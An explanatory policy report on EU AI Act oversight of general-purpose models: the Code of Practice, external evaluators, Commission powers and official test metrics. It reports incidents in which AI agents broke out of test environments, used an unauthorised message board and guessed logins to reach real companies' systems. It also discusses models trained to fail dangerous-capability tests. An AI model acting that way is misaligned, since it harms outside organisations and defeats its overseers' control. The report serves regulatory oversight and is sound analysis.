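The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also gives more detailed advice on who should manage these risks. It analyses the Code's four roles inside a company and includes a checklist for allocating them: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A regulator can check whether a company has filled each role more easily than whether a biology threshold is in the right place.

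The Office can clarify the Code's concepts through guidance without changing the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It plans to review the Code itself at least every two years. Signatories can decline to sign a new version or withdraw at any time, so some might not stay if the Code became much stricter. Those companies would still have to comply with the AI Act, but the Office would have to judge each one's alternative approach separately.

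### A proposal for two triggers

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), which suggests using safety tests to help decide which models count as having systemic risk. The study concerns which developers have the heavier duties, not how those developers must test. Vanschoren wrote it as an outside expert, and the editors state that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

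The "dual-trigger" framework combines capability tests, which measure how advanced a model is in general, with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. Vanschoren argues that both are necessary because a highly capable model isn't always high-risk, while a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack. A companion study examines another criterion, the number of people a model reaches.

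Because safety testing can be expensive, the study recommends reserving the most rigorous tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This partly defeats the purpose of the safety trigger. Suppose model A scores 85 on a capability test and refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while model B scores 60 and refuses 40%. With a capability threshold of 70, model A would get the most rigorous tests. Model B would get them only if its developer intended it for a high-risk use, even though it is much more likely to help an attacker.

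The proposal could also be challenged under the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could object if the Commission classified a mediocre model as posing systemic risk mainly because it behaved badly. However, Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Bad behaviour might count as evidence of impact, but the Commission would still have to show that the impact was large enough.

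Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks as still under development. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Cyber tests are fairly mature, while tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. An official safety trigger would therefore work best for a risk that developers already test extensively. It might still cover risks for which no leading developer has a threshold, such as demographic bias, since the survey includes tests for it.

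### Who tests the models, and what access do they get?

Under the Code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if they show the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip them if they searched early and found no one qualified, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

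Evaluators' access varies a lot. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio had 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are shorter than the 20 business days the Code suggests for most evaluations, though a group that brings finished tests may need less time. AISI has tested a pre-release model with its safeguards off. When METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, they saw the internal version, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review.

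In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring external evaluators of AI models on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the risk area and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

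Those criteria are difficult because few groups have the necessary skills. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and is also developing the biological evaluations for the AI Office's CBRN consortium. If the Office excluded every group that had worked with a developer, its testers would be more independent, but it might lose some of the most experienced ones. A published score would at least let readers see which compromise a developer had made.

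The Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work with a developer over an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, monitoring systems, incident records and models that a company uses only internally. It also asks what evaluators should be free to publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

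Embedded evaluation would probably help most with loss of control, because much of the evidence is in internal logs and incident records. In July, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board for days during a test. An outsider with access only to the finished model couldn't have seen this. Embedded evaluators would learn less about manipulation, since its effects depend on how people outside the company respond.

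The AI Office has some testing experience. It was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran the tests of AI agents in a joint cybersecurity exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its resources are small compared with the number of risks it covers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

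The European Commission says it has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise on evaluation methods and can alert the Office to systemic risks. The panel includes Samwald and Bengio, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter. In November, it discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The last topic might include discrimination or public mental health, but the Commission hasn't said which risks it covers.

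### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission has been able to use these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026:

| Part of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Require a developer to provide documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Article 93 | Request measures to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
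| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The rules for these evaluations give the European Commission much deeper access than most outside testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request source code, model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), access to the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

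When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a public call.

The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A developer that receives preliminary findings ahead of a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond. None of these steps requires an official pass mark, though the Commission would need to explain why the developer's own assessment was inadequate.

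The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

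The European Commission has said that for companies that signed the Code, it will focus on whether they follow it. The Office could therefore ask OpenAI where its measurable tiers for manipulation are. Objecting to the lack of a threshold for discrimination would be harder, because the Code requires tiers only for the four specified risks. But the Office could examine how OpenAI decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk.

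### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known inquiries under these powers concern loss of control. They follow the incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems. The Commission calls these "loss-of-control incidents", although they also involve cyber skills because the agents were taking part in cyber evaluations.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry on 14 October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already voluntarily given the Office documents, which it found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name any companies.

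The Scientific Panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case where a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

These questions make loss of control more concrete than the Code does. A regulator can count containment breaches and check whether a company updated its risk assessment afterwards, without agreeing on how stealthy a model must be to reach a tier. But breach counts can mislead, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly may report more breaches than one that barely looks. Anthropic, for example, missed its fourth case in its first search and found it later.

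The European Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that point, the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers against the two companies. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

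It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that its duties apply to incidents during tests. Stanciuc also reports the opposing view that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which might matter when a supposedly isolated test reaches the internet. But the phrase usually refers to a planned trial, and these companies had intended to run simulations. Whether the Act applies might also depend on whether the model in each incident was already on sale.

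A broad exemption would leave a large gap, because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July during a cyber evaluation. If the Act didn't apply until a model went on sale, the Office might be able to require a good evaluation but have little power to make sure it was run safely.

Other companies have had similar problems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a Google cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the test's scope. A decision about OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore affect how other developers set up their tests.

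### How California and the UK influence testing

California's SB 53 influences testing mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish their thresholds and can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, though the law doesn't prescribe a specific test. This encourages companies to concentrate on the harms the law covers. OpenAI has already adopted the law's figures in its definition of systemic risk. SB 53 defines the size of a harm more clearly than the Code does, but it gives companies no reason to develop tests for manipulation or discrimination.

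AISI influences testing by building and running the tests itself. British law doesn't require developers to submit their models, so AISI depends on their cooperation. Companies nevertheless report its results in their system cards. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Vanschoren notes that Inspect works with models from many developers and includes tests of cybersecurity and safeguards.

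AISI's work could indirectly affect what EU law requires. Under the Code, evaluations should be at least state of the art, so a developer may find it hard to justify a weaker cyber test once AISI has shown that a better one is practical. But the AISI tests that developers cite most often concern cyber offence and loss of control, which already have thresholds, so they raise the standard for those risks more than for the open-ended categories.

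### Should the AI Office set official metrics?

Official metrics would let regulators compare models. OpenAI and SecureBio count refusals differently on the same virology test, and an official rule could settle which method to use. Common thresholds would also make it harder for a company to raise its own limit as its models approach it. Companies that have published little, such as Mistral, would have a clear minimum to report.

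One argument against fixing a test in the Code is that models can outgrow it quickly. Within months, Claude models went from rarely producing a working exploit on Anthropic's Firefox test to almost always producing one. If the Office had chosen that test in a review held every two years, it could have become useless for the strongest models well before the next review. A fixed pass mark might then force developers to treat every new model as dangerous, or let them meet the requirement with an uninformative test.

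Developers could also train their models to do well on an official test. If the test measures dangerous abilities, they have a reason to want low scores, unlike on ordinary benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them while keeping the same ability on similar tasks, which would make the model look safer than it was. This could happen without any intention to cheat, if the developer added the official questions to its safety training as good examples of harmful requests.

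Keeping the questions secret would reduce this problem. Vanschoren points to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that combines public and private questions to prevent gaming. The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logging that would record its use of the model, so the Office could run a secret test without revealing the questions to the developer. The Office could replace the test when models saturated it, and give both the old and new tests to the same models to link the scores. But outside researchers couldn't check whether a secret test was any good, and a unit of 36 people would struggle to maintain one for every risk.

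A common reporting format would be easier to introduce. The Office could require developers to state how they counted refusals, which experts provided the baseline, how long testing lasted and whether safeguards were on. GovAI has proposed a standard format for biological uplift, and much of it could apply to other risks. Developers could still invent better tests, but regulators would know when two scores weren't comparable. The format could also require companies to publish their thresholds before testing, though companies could still choose generous ones.

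The objection about saturation is also weaker for some of the neglected categories. A cyber test becomes too easy as models become more skilled, but a more capable model doesn't automatically score better on a test that compares how it treats identical CVs under different names. Developers could still train for the test, so the Office would need to keep changing the CVs, jobs and languages. It could publish the method and require the results before deciding how large a gap in treatment is acceptable. It would need to consult lawyers and the people affected, as well as evaluation experts, for that decision.
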